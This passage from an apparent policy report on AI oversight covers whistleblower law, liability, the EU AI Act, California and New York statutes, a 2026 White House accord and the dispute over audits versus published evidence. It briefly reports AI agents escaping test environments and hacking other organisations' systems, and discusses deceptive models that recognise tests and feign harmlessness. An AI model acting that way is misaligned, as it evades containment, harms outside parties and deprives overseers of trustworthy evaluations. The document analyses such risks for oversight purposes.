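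Governments have interests of their own. The US Navy needed ships when it helped survey the wartime shipyards, and today's governments want their own AI industries to win. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. These interests don't show that any official would soften a test, but they are a reason to want officials to publish their evidence too.

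### Protecting staff who report problems

Employees can see all seven stages, including the tests that never reach an outside reviewer. Protecting employees who speak up doesn't reduce the company's control over any stage, but it makes hiding a result riskier.

Several people in the asbestos industry objected without success, including the medical officer who resigned from Turner Brothers and the consultant whom the Philip Carey Company dropped. Legal protection might have helped them take their evidence to a factory inspector. It would have helped Gardner less, because he could already have spoken out, at the risk of losing money for the laboratory.

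AI companies have had similar internal warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails.

California's Senate Bill 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches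 of the AI Act since August 2026.

Whistleblowers are an unreliable source of test results. They may misunderstand a test they saw only part of, and they may reveal information that helps an attacker or a competitor. Reporting to a regulator instead of a newspaper reduces the second risk, provided the regulator has someone who can understand the report.

### Liability and a duty to test

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find out about it first. But if a court punishes the company only for dangers it knew about, it may prefer not to look. The *Borel* ruling dealt with this by holding manufacturers to a duty to test. This duty limits the company's freedom at the first stage, when it chooses the question, and at the last, when it decides what to do.

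In 1943 Gardner's sponsors could decline to repeat the mouse experiment without obvious consequences. If they had expected to explain that decision in court, the $10,000 would have seemed cheap. But the lawsuits were decades away, so even a clear duty might not have worried them much.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can already enforce voluntary AI standards to some extent. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent ask what would have been reasonable, and an industry's usual practice doesn't settle the question. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat's owners had breached their duty by not carrying a working radio receiver. Other tugs commonly lacked one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

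Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the reasoning into a formula under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose another round of tests costs $5 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster. The expected saving is $10 million, so the company should run the tests. The formula is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and nobody knows that probability for AI catastrophes.

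Liability also stops working well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $300 billion that risks causing $3 trillion of damage can lose only a tenth of the damage it risks. Nuclear power has the same problem, and Kierans and colleagues describe how the United States caps the industry's liability at the insurance available. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap does nothing to limit the damage. They find a more useful precedent in the rule that a nuclear operator remains liable for what third parties do if it failed to secure its plant. A similar rule for AI could make a developer liable for an attack by someone who stole or misused its model.

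The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. U.S. courts are beginning to work out the rules case by case. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

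### What the law required in December 2026

The three main AI safety laws require developers to assess and describe risks, but none requires an outside evaluator to test every frontier model before release.

| Law | Outside evaluation | Models used only inside the company | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act requires evaluation, by insiders or outsiders; the code asks signatories to use outsiders, with two exceptions | Mostly outside the Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
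| California's SB 53 | The developer must say how it uses outsiders and how far they took part | Covered | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by up-to-date methods and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, also requires outside evaluators. A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether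 the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable, since few people are qualified, but it gives a developer little reason to help train more. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

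The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that intends to sell a model must still assess it during development under the code. But a model that a company keeps to itself to speed up its research may be exempt, even though Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns that kind of use.

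This gap could soon matter in a real case. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them in October how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. The opposing argument is that an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has affected people's rights, even if its developer meant to keep it in a test environment.

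California's law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Unlike Saranac's sponsors, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

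California requires developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new office to oversee developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

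1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The first layer covers training, so the accord applies to models that the EU's law may miss. The third layer is a promise of an outside check on the company's controls, which is narrower than letting outsiders repeat its danger tests. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its biology test as planned without asking whether the test was any good.

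The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

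The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that his AI task force has since told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If Kierans and colleagues are right about negligence, the promises could still matter in court, because a company that had signed and then hired no auditor would struggle to argue after a disaster that hiring one would have been unreasonable.

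The accord also lets each company decide who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, auditors who do the work properly risk being undercut by those who don't. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would profit from rules that favoured established auditors. But they are right about the incentive, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat illustrate.

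### Evidence first or audits first?

Four days before the companies signed the accord, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of verifying and auditing was premature. An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might escape human control. Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about this danger are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate the main questions as scientists would and to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

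Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from faster progress, could help write the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra's employer, METR, carries out such investigations, but publication would expose METR to criticism too.

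Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from the access companies had promised outside evaluators and examines how to make the results useful. The distinction in its title is sound. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and learn little if the company narrows the questions, or learn a great deal and be unable to publish it. Apollo had the first problem in its work at OpenAI, and METR had the second in its study of Anthropic's research speed.

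Developers answer that openness has dangers of its own. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a 2024 paper from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It suggests that researchers could use a model through a controlled software connection, without holding a copy. This protects the model but restricts what they can examine. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access than before, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless.

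The sharpest conflict is that Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for competitors to copy, while Anthropic redacted details from METR's report because competitors might copy them. The two positions are easier to reconcile if companies separate methods for making models safer from methods for making them more capable. Sharing a better way to catch a misbehaving agent clearly benefits the public, while sharing a faster way to train one could speed up the race. Some methods make models both safer and more capable, and companies will disagree about how to classify them.

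Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some trade secrets. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but not its prompts or code. Anthropic accepts that outside evaluators should be independent and should see internal data. So the disagreement is mostly about how much readers should have to take on trust and who decides what to remove.

Desai and Cotra also disagree less than they seem to, because an audit can answer more than one kind of question. An auditor can already check whether a company ran every test it promised, used the most capable version of the model and reported the bad scores along with the good ones. These checks require records and access, but no agreed theory of AI risk. Whether the scores show that the model is safe is a scientific question, which an auditor can't settle while specialists still disagree about how to measure the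 danger.
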